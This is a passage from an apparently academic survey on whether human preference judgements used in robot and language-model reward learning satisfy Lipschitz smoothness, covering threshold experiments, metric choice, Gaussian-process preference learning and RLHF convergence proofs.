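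These preferences still pass the near-tie test with a constant of 0.5/0.21, or about 2.4 per cube, because similar cups always tie. Researchers who compare only near-identical clips could therefore conclude that preferences are smooth and miss a jump that appears when they compare each clip with a third, more distant one.

Luce's coffee drinker is a thought experiment, and the sharp limit is a simplification. In perception experiments, the chance that people notice a difference usually rises gradually with its size. Horan (2018), in *Threshold Luce Rules*, notes that Luce proposed two theories of imperfect discrimination in the late 1950s. The later one fits the experiments better because its choice probabilities change gradually with utility. For pairs of options, it is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model. The limits of perception can therefore support either thresholds or smooth preferences,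 depending on which theory is used.

### Tversky's threshold rule

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, looked for people who choose by a threshold. Such a person compares two options on the most important attribute and considers the others only if the difference is too small to matter. Tversky's example is an employer who hires the candidate with the higher IQ score, unless the scores are within 3 points of each other, in which case the employer hires the more experienced candidate.

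In the first experiment, students chose between gambles and could not say they were indifferent. Gamble A offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00. Each gamble from B to E had a chance of winning 1/24 higher and a prize 25 cents lower than the one before, so E offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. A disc with a black sector showed the chance of winning without giving a number, which made small differences hard to judge.

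Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates for signs of the rule. The eight who showed them compared each pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions. Six of them made majority choices that formed cycles, and the violation of transitivity was statistically significant for five of the six. One student chose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 85%, C over D 80% and D over E 85%, but E over A 85%. Another student described choosing the higher prize when the chances of winning were close and the higher chance when they were far apart. When asked, the student did not think this could lead to intransitive choices but was not sure.

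Cyclic choices became less common when Tversky doubled the differences in probability, as a threshold rule predicts. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles and 6 with the larger differences.

These cycles rule out a utility with an increasing link, but they don't show that P jumps. A person with a fixed threshold and no noise would always choose A over similar gambles and never over distant ones. The student with the cycle above chose A over B 75% of the time, over C 70%, over D 45% and over E 15%, which looks more like a gradual decline than a jump.

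The second experiment is a better test. Thirty-six students chose between college applicants described by percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Fifteen passed the screening. Tversky estimated how large a gap in intellectual ability had to be to decide each student's choice, then gave each student five new applicants whose ability ranks were spaced to match that threshold. The applicants with lower ability scored higher on the other two attributes. The totals below combine the choices of all 15 students.

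| Gap in intellectual ability | Choices of the applicant with lower ability |
|---|---|
| Half the threshold | 140 of 180 (78%) |
| Equal to the threshold | 67 of 135 (50%) |
| 1.5 times the threshold | 16 of 90 (18%) |
| Twice the threshold | 2 of 45 (4%) |

With a sharp threshold, the percentages would drop straight from 100% to 0%. Instead, they fall steadily, although errors in the estimated thresholds could account for some of this. The experiment supports the idea that people give little weight to small differences, but P has a steep slope here rather than a visible jump.

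Preferences can cycle without a threshold. Suppose options have two attributes, and x's advantage over y is the difference in the second attribute plus the cube of the difference in the first. Cubing makes small differences matter less and large ones more, but smoothly. If x = (0, 6), y = (1, 3) and z = (2, 0), then the advantage of x over y is 3 − 1 = 2, that of y over z is also 3 − 1 = 2, and that of z over x is 8 − 6 = 2. With a logistic link, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each 88% of the time. This preference function is still Lipschitz on any bounded set. Tversky proved more generally that if people add up such differences over three or more attributes, their preferences are transitive only if every difference counts in proportion to its size.

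Researchers still dispute whether anyone's preferences are really cyclic. A person whose ranking is transitive but changes from day to day can also produce cyclic majorities. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace the controversy to Tversky's statistical analysis, which did not allow each participant to have a different true ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsidered Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity was lacking. The outcome matters for whether a utility exists but has little bearing on the Lipschitz condition, since cycles and jumps in preferences can each occur without the other.

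### Certainty and absolute priorities

People often give extra weight to certain outcomes. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% of them took the certain amount. When both chances were divided by four, to 25% for 3,000 and 20% for 4,000, the larger prize was chosen by 65% of them. This certainty effect violates expected utility theory, in which dividing both chances by the same number can't change the choice. It therefore violates the axiom about mixtures that Ok and Weaver need for their result on Lipschitz utilities.

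The certainty effect could come from a jump at certainty, where even a tiny risk lowers an option's value by a fixed amount, or equally from a slope that gets steep near 100%. Choices at 100%, 80%, 25% and 20% can't distinguish the two. That would require options at 99%, 99.9% and so on. The existing choices therefore show at most a steep slope, along with an inconsistency that expected utility can't explain.

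The textbook example of a discontinuous preference is a lexicographic one, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. A robot's owner might always prefer the safer of two motions and consider speed only if they are exactly equally safe. Compare a slow motion with a fast one whose safety score is 0.5. The slow one wins if its score is 0.51, 0.501 or 0.5001, but loses if it is exactly 0.5. The ranking itself jumps at that point, so even the economists' weaker form of continuity fails.

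Gerard Debreu used this example in the 1950s to show that some complete rankings have no utility function. If one existed, a fast motion would have a higher utility than a slow one at each safety level, and the two numbers would form the ends of an interval. Intervals for different safety levels couldn't overlap, because any motion at a higher level beats any at a lower level. Every interval contains a fraction, so each safety level would have a fraction of its own. But there are more safety levels between 0 and 1 than fractions, so no such utility function exists.

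This is a true jump, but it comes from a definition, not from data. Nobody could follow the rule exactly, because it requires detecting arbitrarily small differences in safety. If people's impressions of safety had even a little continuous random error, two motions would almost never look equally safe, so speed would almost never matter. Someone who wants to put safety first and still care about speed needs to ignore small differences in safety, as in Tversky's threshold rule.

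### How noise turns a jump into a slope

Defenders of the Lipschitz condition can reply that P is a probability, and that noise and averaging smooth out the jumps in individual judgements. Suppose that someone considers it acceptable for a robot to pass at least 30 cm away from them, but not closer. They misjudge distances by a random error that has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The chance that they judge a pass at x centimetres acceptable is then

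A(x) = Φ((x − 30)/2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This chance rises from about 2% at 26 cm to 98% at 34 cm. The slope is steepest at 30 cm, where it is 1/(2√(2π)), or about 0.2 per centimetre. So A is Lipschitz with a constant of 20 per metre, even though the person's standard is a sharp cutoff.

We can turn this into a model of comparisons. Suppose that the person judges each of two passes separately, picks the acceptable one if only one seems acceptable, and otherwise flips a coin. Then

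P(x ≻ y) = (1 + A(x) − A(y))/2

which is the linear link with A as the utility. The preference function has half the constant of A, 10 per metre. Here a threshold plus noise produces exactly the kind of preference that the defenders assume.

Averaging over people whose thresholds differ has a similar effect. In Tversky's second experiment, the sets of applicants corresponded to thresholds from 6 to 24 percentile points. If the acceptable distance varies across the population with a standard deviation of 10 cm around 30 cm, and each person's perceptual noise still has a standard deviation of 2 cm, the combined standard deviation is √(2² + 10²), or about 10.2 cm. The steepest slope of the average then falls from 20 to about 4 per metre.

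The reply is correct, but a finite constant can still be too large to be useful. Suppose a learner wants to know A to within 0.1 and assumes nothing except the Lipschitz constant of 20 per metre. To ensure that A changes by at most 0.1 across a cell, it must divide the space into cells no wider than 0.1/20 metres, or 5 mm. That means 1,000 cells along a 5-metre line and a million in a 5-metre square. Even one judgement per cell would be far too many to ask of anyone. With the varied population, the cells can be about 2.5 cm wide, but the square still needs nearly 40,000.

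Most of this effort is wasted, because A hardly changes except within a few centimetres of the cutoff. A global Lipschitz constant must be large enough for the steepest place, so it allows A to change that fast everywhere. A learner that assumed a single cutoff could search for it by repeatedly asking about the middle of the remaining interval and discarding half. Without noise, ten questions would narrow 5 metres down to about 5 mm. With the 2 cm noise, it would take a few dozen. When people judge by thresholds, assuming a threshold is therefore much more useful than assuming smoothness, even though both assumptions are true.

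The constant also grows as the judgements improve, so methods that make the labels more reliable make the Lipschitz assumption less useful. If the interface displayed the distance and reduced the error to 2 mm, the constant would be 200 per metre, and it would grow without bound as the noise shrank to zero. Majority votes make the slope steeper too. Near the cutoff, the majority of three independent judgements changes 1.5 times as fast as a single judgement, and the majority of five almost 1.9 times as fast.

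Averaging over people can also introduce cycles. Suppose a third of the raters rank three trajectories A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. Swamy and colleagues consider the pooled choices of many raters unlikely to be transitive, even if each rater is consistent. Pooling can therefore smooth the preference function but leave no utility function that represents it.

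### Jumps that survive averaging

Averaging over people smooths a threshold only if different people have it in different places. When people share a threshold, it remains in the average, as it does in used-car prices. Lacetera, Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Heuristic Thinking and Limited Attention in the Car Market*, analysed more than 22 million sales at American wholesale auctions. Cars with 79,900 to 79,999 miles on the odometer sold for about $210 more on average than cars with 80,000 to 80,100 miles, but for only $10 less than cars with 79,800 to 79,899 miles.

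Sellers know about this and bring more cars to auction just before a 10,000-mile mark, so the cars on either side could differ in other ways. Lacetera and colleagues therefore compared cars of the same make, model, body style and age. Prices still dropped by about $150 to $200 at each 10,000-mile mark up to 100,000, and by about $20 at the 1,000-mile marks. In a smaller sample from Canada, prices dropped at multiples of 10,000 kilometres but not at multiples of 10,000 miles, which suggests that buyers respond to the number on the display rather than to wear on the car. *Estimating the Effect of Salience in Wholesale and Retail Car Markets* (2013) reports similar drops in the prices that ordinary buyers pay.

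The explanation is that people focus on the leftmost digit and partly ignore the rest. In the model of Lacetera and colleagues, buyers count the first digit in full but discount the remaining miles by a share θ, estimated at about 0.31. A car with 49,000 miles feels like one with 40,000 + 0.69 × 9,000 = 46,210 miles. At 50,000 miles there is nothing left to discount, so going from 49,999 to 50,000 feels like adding about 3,100 miles.

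Of all the evidence here, this comes closest to a true jump. A very steep slope would also fit, because mileage comes in whole numbers and the price comparison covers about 100 miles on each side. But the drop survives averaging over millions of sales, because everyone reads the same digits. Buyers may differ in how much they neglect the later digits, which changes the size of the drop but not its position.

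The drop is also small, about 2% of the average price of $10,301. Suppose a logistic link gives the probability that a buyer chooses one car over another, and $1,000 is worth one unit of utility. A $200 drop then changes that probability by at most 0.05 at each mark, so the Lipschitz condition can fail and still be a good approximation. A jump from harmless to harmful would be much larger.

Many thresholds in robotics and language tasks are shared in the same way. People agree about whether a cup fell over, and a fallen cup is easy to see, so perceptual noise does little to smooth the threshold. The same applies to whether a program runs, or whether a sum is right once the judge has checked it. If the metric treats a trajectory where the cup falls as close to one where it stays upright, the preference function will have a jump or something very near to one. Noise and averaging smooth the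 function best when cutoffs are private and hard to measure, such as how close a robot can come before it makes someone uncomfortable.

Developers of language models often train for correctness separately from preferences. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference training as largely concerned with style and with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs no human comparisons. This removes some of the sharpest jumps from the preference data. Jumps remain in judgements about harm, which often can't be checked automatically, so developers still depend on people or on models that imitate them.

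## The case that smoothness depends on how distance is measured

In the example of the spilled cup, people's judgements break the Lipschitz condition if distance depends only on the arm's joint angles, but not necessarily if it also depends on the cup's position. More generally, preferences can only be Lipschitz with respect to a particular metric.

The theory leaves the choice of metric to the user. In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook on learning by trial and error, the metric can be arbitrary as long as the learner knows it. *Learning to Control in Metric Space with Optimal Regret* (2019) likewise assumes only that the learner already has a proper distance between states. Such proofs hold for any metric that satisfies the Lipschitz condition, but they don't show how to find one.

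### Units, time steps and delays

Suppose a robot carries a cup, and utility is −10|θ| − 2|x|, where θ is the cup's tilt in radians and x its sideways offset in metres. With straight-line distance between (θ, x) pairs, the Lipschitz constant is about 10. A learner given only this constant must allow for a change of 10 per metre of offset, although the true change is 2, so it tests offsets about five times too finely. If someone records x in centimetres, the constant is still about 10, but the learner must now allow for a change of 10 per centimetre, although the true change is 0.02, so it tests offsets about 500 times too finely. A finite constant stays finite when the units change, but the bound it gives can become too loose to be useful.

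Measuring the distance between whole motions also requires choosing how to combine the distances at each moment. Suppose two motions are recorded at 50 moments, and utility falls by 1 for each centimetre closer the hand gets to a person at its closest approach. If the motions are 1 cm apart at every moment, their utilities differ by at most 1. Using the largest distance gives this limit, while using the sum, 50 cm, gives a limit of 50.

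Summing the distances across steps works better when utility is the total of the rewards for each step. If each reward changes by up to 1 per centimetre, and the motions are 50 cm apart at one step and identical at the others, their utilities differ by at most 50, which is the limit the sum gives. With the largest distance at any step, the Lipschitz constant is 50 and the limit is 2,500.

A short delay can put two nearly identical motions far apart. If a hand moves at 2 metres per second and the robot records 20 positions per second, the same motion started one step late is 10 cm away at every moment in mid-movement. Few observers would notice a delay of a twentieth of a second. People can judge distant trajectories alike without violating the Lipschitz condition, but the learner can't use it to generalize from one motion to the other. Some distances, such as the Fréchet distance, align the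 motions in time first, but they are a poor choice when timing matters, as when a robot must let go of an object just as someone takes it.

### Text

A common way to measure the distance between two texts is to count the words one must add, delete or replace to turn one into the other. By this measure, opposite statements can be close together and equivalent ones far apart. "It is safe to take these two drugs together" is one word away from "It is not safe to take these two drugs together", which reverses the advice, but eight words away from "You can combine these medicines without risk", which means nearly the same.

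The Lipschitz condition still holds, but only because some L always satisfies it when distinct texts are at least a fixed distance apart. Here that distance is one word, and probabilities differ by at most 1, so L = 1 always works. A smaller L could restrict preferences, but adding the word "not" can change them enough to rule out most useful values. If people choose the correct sentence over its negation 95% of the time, L must be at least 0.45 per word, and the near-tie inequality then restricts nothing for texts that differ by two or more words.

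Under any metric, there is a positive minimum distance between different texts in a finite set, and the Lipschitz constant of a utility on that set is at most the utility's range divided by that distance. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) describes the two extreme ways to measure distance between states. Every bounded function is Lipschitz if any two different states are at distance 1, while only constant functions are Lipschitz if all states are at distance 0.

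*Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) applies a Lipschitz condition to medical multiple-choice questions, under which similar question-answer pairs should get similar correctness scores. Two answers to the same question can differ by one word, such as "increase" and "decrease", so with a metric based on wording alone, a right and a wrong answer would have to get similar scores. Under the paper's method, dissimilar pairs should also get different predictions. The Lipschitz condition doesn't require this added rule, which seems too strong, since the correct answers to two unrelated questions should both be classified as correct.

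Some researchers propose measuring distance in a language model's internal representation of the text. This helps only if negating a statement changes that representation more than rewording it does.

### Choosing a metric to make the assumption true

The utility −√|x| from the button example isn't Lipschitz in the fingertip's offset x, because it is infinitely steep at the centre. But it has Lipschitz constant 1 if we define the distance between x and y as √|x − y|. This metric stretches short distances, turning 0.01 into 0.1, so the learner needs 100 cells between 0 and 1 to keep the change in utility within each cell below 0.1. It would need only 10 for a utility with constant 1 in the ordinary distance. Regret also grows faster. For learners that receive numerical scores, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* gives a worst-case lower bound of order T^(3/4) under the stretched metric and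 T^(2/3) under the ordinary one.

Taken to its limit, this trick works for every utility. Define

d(τ, τ') = |u(τ) − u(τ')|

If we define the distance d between two trajectories as the absolute difference in their utilities, any utility has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, even one that jumps when a robot presses a button. This d is a pseudometric, because different trajectories with equal utility are at distance 0. Le Lan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for distances built from the long-run value of actions in each state. If people's choices form cycles and no utility exists, we can define the distance between two trajectories as the largest difference in their probabilities of being preferred to any third trajectory. The preference function then has Lipschitz constant 1 in each argument.

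Any utility function u is Lipschitz under the distance d(x, y) = |u(x) − u(y)|, so calling preferences Lipschitz without specifying the metric tells us nothing about them. A learner can't use this distance either, because computing it requires knowing u, which the learner is trying to infer from the comparisons.

A learner can use a similar construction if its information comes from elsewhere. *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* (2008) starts with known limits on how much the payoffs of two options can differ. For example, an advertiser might know that advertisements in the same product category have similar payoffs. The distance between two options is the smallest total of these limits along any chain of options connecting them, so the payoff has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

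A useful metric must therefore be known before anyone collects the comparisons, and it must keep trajectories that people judge differently apart. It must also keep many of the trajectories that people judge alike close together. Without this third requirement, a metric that assigns distance 1 to any two different trajectories would qualify, even though it is useless.

An experiment by Le Lan and colleagues shows why the third requirement matters. They generated random decision problems with 200 states, revealed the optimal values of some states and predicted the value of each remaining state from its nearest neighbour among those revealed. One metric set the distance between two states to 0 if they behaved identically and to 1 otherwise. The optimal value is Lipschitz under this metric, but the predictions were poor because most states had no close neighbour. Predictions were good under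 a metric built from differences in the optimal values of actions, but computing that metric requires already knowing the values to be predicted.

### Features and Gaussian processes

In robotics, designers usually choose the metric by describing each trajectory with a few features. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) models utility as a weighted sum of such features and uses distances between feature vectors to avoid asking nearly the same question twice in one batch. Under Euclidean distance between feature vectors, the Lipschitz constant of this utility is the length of its weight vector.

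Features can also account for jumps in utility, for example by recording whether the cup stayed upright. Utility can then be Lipschitz in the features, although the features jump as the path changes. The robot still has to predict which paths knock the cup over, but it no longer has to learn this from people's preferences.

A Gaussian process replaces the weighted sum with a probability distribution over utility functions. A function called the kernel says how strongly the utilities of two trajectories are correlated before the learner has seen any comparisons. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, give a typical example:

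k(x, x') = s² exp(−½ Σ (x_i − x'_i)²/ℓ_i²)

Here x_i is the i-th feature, s sets the typical size of utilities, and ℓ_i is the feature's length-scale, roughly how far the feature must change before utility changes much.

The kernel encodes the smoothness assumption. Let r be the straight-line distance between two trajectories after dividing each feature by its length-scale. The root-mean-square difference between their utilities is at most s·r. This is a Lipschitz condition with constant s that holds on average over the possible utility functions, so individual functions can be steeper. Dividing by the length-scale also makes r independent of the units, since switching from metres to centimetres multiplies both the feature and its length-scale by 100.

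The designer chooses the form of the metric in advance, and learners commonly fit its length-scales to the comparisons. A feature that people ignore can get a very long length-scale. But this kernel can only approximate a jump, and it needs a short length-scale to do so, which weakens predictions across the feature's whole range. For jumps that come from limited perception, Benavoli and Azzimonti offer a model that keeps the utility smooth and puts a threshold in the choices.

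*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to robots. Its algorithm models utility as a Gaussian process in a few hand-made features and updates the model after each answer using a probit link. It scores each possible next pair by the uncertainty about the answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the utility were known. The score is zero for identical trajectories and high for pairs where the algorithm can't predict the answer but the person should find the choice easy.

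The main term of their kernel is exp(−θD²), where D is the straight-line distance between the features and θ is a single number for all of them, so units matter again. For example, suppose θ is 1 and two golf shots have the same speed but angles that differ by 10 degrees. If the designer records angles in radians, the term is 0.97 and the algorithm treats the shots as almost the same. If the designer uses degrees, the term is practically zero and the algorithm treats them as unrelated.

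They first tested the method on simulated driving and ball-tossing tasks, with simulated people whose utility was a linear or quadratic function of the features. For quadratic utilities, the Gaussian process predicted choices better than a weighted sum. For linear ones, the weighted sum learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up. Choosing informative pairs worked better than picking pairs at random. Both kinds of utility are smooth, so the simulations don't show how the method performs when utility jumps.

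In the user study, ten people taught a robot to play a version of mini-golf. Each person gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot had no access to the targets' scores or positions, and its only features were the speed and angle of the shot. Each method learned from 15 comparisons per person.

| Method | Choices predicted correctly | Rating of the final shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
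| Gaussian process, informative pairs | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random pairs | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum, informative pairs | 62% | 3.4 |

The first method was significantly better than the other two on both measures, although the test had only five pairs per person, or 50 in total. The weighted sum did badly because it always peaks at the edge of the possible shots, so it can't score a target in the middle highest. People's utility may well have jumped at the edges of the targets, but the smooth model still helped the robot find good shots.

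### Learning the metric from people

Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to design the features, because a full trajectory has too many dimensions for their method. Poor features can place trajectories close together even when people judge them differently. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) started with hand-made features for lane position, speed, heading and collision avoidance, then trained a neural network on each of 15 drivers' comparisons to add one more feature. Accuracy on new comparisons rose for 14 of the 15, by 2% to 21%.

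The network's inputs were mostly the same quantities used to compute the hand-made features, so the gain probably came from measuring them differently. The hand-made heading feature was the sine of the car's angle, with 90 degrees as straight ahead. The sine is almost flat there, so being 5 degrees off course changes the feature by only 0.004. For one driver, the learned feature had a sharp peak at straight ahead, which suggests that this person cared about deviations that barely changed the original feature.

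Features learned from preference comparisons aren't available until those comparisons have been made. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore asks people about similarity first. Each person sees three trajectories and picks the two most alike, without saying which is better. A neural network converts each trajectory into a short list of numbers, and training moves the lists for the similar pair closer together and the third list further away. The robot then uses these lists to learn each person's preferences with the Bradley–Terry model.

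In a simple grid world, the resulting metric differed from ordinary distance. It rated two paths with different routes as similar if both stayed far from a laptop and kept a cup on its side. It rated paths with similar routes as dissimilar if they differed in the cup's angle and the distance to the laptop. In a harder simulation, each trajectory of a robot arm consisted of 2,037 numbers, but the simulated people's preferences depended on only four features. The method predicted those preferences better than the alternatives when it had 1,000 similarity answers, but no better than chance when it had 100.

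Ten people then each gave 100 similarity answers and 100 preferences. The learned lists predicted the relevant features about twice as well as those from an untrained network, and they predicted preferences better. This held even for people whose similarity answers the researchers had left out of training. The gains were much smaller than in simulation. The researchers had also told participants which two features mattered, so the study doesn't show that the method can discover them unaided. Some participants judged similarity differently depending on the viewing angle, or struggled when both features changed at once.

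Answers about similarity show only which distances are larger. Doubling every distance would leave the answers unchanged, so they can't determine the Lipschitz constant. A sample of answers also can't cover every pair. Research on fair classification has the same problem, because *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) defines fairness as a Lipschitz condition under an assumed measure of similarity between people. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) instead suggests asking experts to score a small sample of pairs, but points out that no such sample can guarantee the condition for everyone.

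The learned metric also depends on what the robot records. Standard neural networks are continuous, so if the data contain only joint angles, two arm motions that are close enough will get almost the same list of numbers, even if only one knocks over the cup.

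## The case for proofs that do not need smooth preferences

A metric is of little use to a learner if it assigns a small distance between a motion that spills a cup and one that doesn't. Many proofs about learning from trajectory comparisons avoid this difficulty by using assumptions that don't require measuring the distance between trajectories.

Some proofs restrict what people's preferences can look like. Zhu and colleagues assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the preference function belongs to a known set of limited complexity. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) turns comparisons into estimated rewards that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use. This requires a link function that is nowhere too flat.

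Other proofs, including those in *PARL* and *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, require something to change gradually with the policy's parameters. So do the proofs for two methods that adjust the policy directly, without a reward model: Zhang and Ying's zeroth-order policy gradient (ZPG), and a successor in *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) that works when the link function is unknown.

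| Paper | Object and condition | Variable | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Utility is linear, with bounded features and weights | Features | Assumed |
| Chen and colleagues | Preference function lies in a known set of limited complexity | Pairs of trajectories | Assumed, with a complexity bound for linear and similar models |
| Wang and colleagues | Link has a minimum slope | Utility difference | Called common, and supported by proofs of what fails without it |
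| *PARL* | Utility, policy and several derivatives are Lipschitz | Reward and policy parameters | Called standard or common in part, otherwise needed for the method |
| Zhang and Ying (ZPG) | Inverse link is Lipschitz | Choice probability | Holds for the Bradley–Terry model |
| | Average utility is β-smooth | Policy parameters | Called standard |
| Zhang and Ying (Sign-SZPO) | Link is β-smooth, with a positive slope at a tie | Utility difference | Holds for the Bradley–Terry model |
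| | Average utility is β-smooth | Policy parameters | Called standard, and said to hold for some simple environments |
| *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* | Policy is Lipschitz | Policy parameters | Proved |

Unlike ARC-DUELLI, these conditions don't require similar trajectories to have similar utilities. They also don't require the policy to change gradually with the state. Zhu and colleagues, *PARL* and both papers by Zhang and Ying use simulated judges in their experiments, so they don't test whether the assumptions hold for people.

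### Restricting the possible preferences

Zhu and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector to B, so utility has a Lipschitz constant of at most B in the features. A feature can still jump, like the one that records whether the cup stayed upright. For a language model, the features usually come from the pretrained network with its last layer removed.

If the features omit something people care about, more comparisons won't fix the learner's error. The comparisons also have to cover the relevant options. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which a learner that picks the action with the highest estimated utility loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. A learner that lowers its estimates for poorly covered options avoids this, and its loss shrinks like 1/√n with n comparisons.

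Chen and colleagues' learner doesn't need a utility function. It starts with a set of candidate preference functions that includes the true one, and they measure the complexity of this set by its eluder dimension. In a sequence of trajectory pairs, a pair is surprising if two candidates nearly agree on all the earlier pairs but clearly disagree on this one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest possible sequence in which every pair is surprising. For preferences that are linear in d known features, it is at most of order d, up to a logarithmic factor.

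Their algorithm, PbOP, keeps every candidate that fits the answers so far and every policy that could still be the best. It then runs the two remaining policies whose comparison is most uncertain. Regret over K rounds grows like √K, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of states. But the guarantee covers only how much data PbOP needs, and Chen and colleagues describe the algorithm as computationally inefficient.

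Requiring a finite eluder dimension can also exclude preferences that jump. Suppose people prefer motions that end to the right of some line, and the learner doesn't know where the line is. It compares one motion after another with a fixed motion far to the left. For any new end position, there are two candidate lines, one just to each side of it, that agree on all earlier positions and disagree on this one. The eluder dimension is therefore infinite and the regret bound guarantees nothing, even though a learner with noise-free answers could find the line quickly by repeatedly halving the interval. The theorem can handle a jump more easily when its location is known, because a feature can then record which side of the line each motion ended on, and the problem disappears.

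### Why the slope of the link matters

When preferences come from a linear utility and a curved link, the bound of Chen and colleagues on the eluder dimension grows with r², where r is the ratio of the link's largest slope to its smallest. The number of comparisons needed for a given average regret then grows with r² too. For the logistic link, if utilities differ by at most B, this ratio is

r = (2 + e^B + e^(−B))/4

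| Largest utility difference | Win rate at that difference | r | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.27 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 5.5 | 31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 38 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5,500 | 30 million |

The condition is harmless when all the options are close in utility but very restrictive when some are far better than others. Long trajectories make it more restrictive, because small differences at each step can add up to a large total.

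The same problem appears in the method of Wang and colleagues, which keeps a list of utility functions that fit the answers so far. When the reinforcement learning algorithm needs the utility of a new trajectory, the method checks whether the functions on the list agree on how that trajectory compares with a fixed reference trajectory. If they do, the method supplies a number without new comparisons. Otherwise it collects many comparisons of the two trajectories, applies the inverse link to the win rate and removes the functions that no longer fit.

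This saves human effort, because the number of comparisons depends on how hard the utility is to learn, not on how many trajectories the algorithm tries. But that number grows like 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the link. For the logistic link, α can shrink exponentially with trajectory length. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and conjecture that a local measure of the slope could replace the global one.

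One of their examples shows that some lower bound is necessary. Suppose people always choose the first of three outcomes over the second, and the second over the third. The system can take the second outcome for certain or a gamble with equal chances of the first and third. If the utilities are 1, 0 and −0.5, the gamble is better by 0.25. If they are 0.5, 0 and −1, the certain outcome is better by 0.25. Both sets of utilities fit every possible comparison of outcomes, so no number of such comparisons can show which action is best. People's mistakes are useful because how often they choose the worse option reveals how much worse it is.

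The learner also needs to know the shape of the link. In a second example, the first outcome beats the second 70% of the time, the second beats the third 80% of the time, and the first beats the third 90.3% of the time. The logistic link explains these numbers with utilities of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A link made of straight segments explains them equally well with 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now let the gamble give the first outcome with probability 0.61 and the third with probability 0.39. Its average utility is −0.024 under the logistic link, so the certain outcome is better, but 0.005 under the other link, so the gamble is better. (The published proof has the two probabilities the wrong way round, which makes the certain outcome better under both links.)

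### Following the slope without a reward model

ZPG never estimates the utility of trajectories in general. It only estimates whether a small change to the policy would help. "Zeroth-order" means that it estimates a slope from function values alone. Each update has five steps:

1. Pick a random direction v in the space of the policy's d parameters, and move the parameters a distance μ in that direction to get a second policy.
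2. Run both policies N times, and pair each trajectory from one with a trajectory from the other.
3. Ask M people about each pair and record the fraction who prefer the trajectory from the second policy. Replace fractions below Δ with Δ and fractions above 1 − Δ with 1 − Δ.
4. Apply the inverse link to each fraction and average the results. This estimates how much higher the second policy's average utility is.
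5. Multiply the estimate by d/μ and by v, and move the parameters a small step in the resulting direction.

One random direction gives only a crude estimate of the slope, but the errors tend to cancel over many updates.

Zhang and Ying's proof needs two conditions. The first is that the inverse link is Lipschitz between Δ and 1 − Δ, so that a small error in step 3 doesn't become a huge one in step 4. This is again a lower bound on the link's slope. In theory, Δ should be the win rate of the worst possible trajectory against the best. If utilities can differ by 20, the logistic link gives a Δ of about 2 × 10^(−9) and an inverse with a Lipschitz constant of about 490 million. In their experiments, Zhang and Ying set Δ to 0.001. This reduces the constant to about 1,000, but the algorithm then treats any utility difference above 6.9 as 6.9.

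The second condition is that the policy's average utility is β-smooth in its parameters, so a slope measured over the distance μ is close to the slope at the current policy. A large μ makes this approximation worse, but a small one makes the two policies so similar that errors in the votes hide the difference between them.

Suppose we pick one of the algorithm's successive policies at random. With the best choice of μ, the average squared length of the gradient there is at most of order

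Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N

where H is the number of steps in a trajectory and T the number of updates. The first term is the usual cost of searching with function values alone. The second comes from asking a limited number of people about each pair, and the third from running each policy a limited number of times.

Bringing the whole expression below ε takes on the order of d^8·H³/ε^5 judgements, up to a logarithmic factor. Doubling the number of parameters, d, multiplies this by 256. The bound is too large to be of practical use for a modern neural network, although the true requirement could be much lower.

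The guarantee is also only local. A small gradient means that no small change to the policy helps much, and this can be true of a poor policy. Zhang and Ying expect that convexity or a similar condition would give a global guarantee, but call such conditions "often questionable in practice".

The main experiment on ZPG shows that the method doesn't need neighbouring states to have similar rewards. An agent moved around a grid of 25 cells for 20 steps, and each move went in the opposite direction 40% of the time. Each cell had an even chance of holding a random reward, positive or negative, independently of the cells next to it. ZPG reached an average return of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for a standard method that first trains a reward model. But the policy had only 100 parameters, and ZPG used a billion simulated judgements.

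### How a random policy smooths a jump

Recall the random policy that draws an action a from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, where utility is 1 if a is positive and 0 otherwise. Its average utility is smooth in θ despite the jump:

V(θ) = P(a > 0) = Φ(θ)

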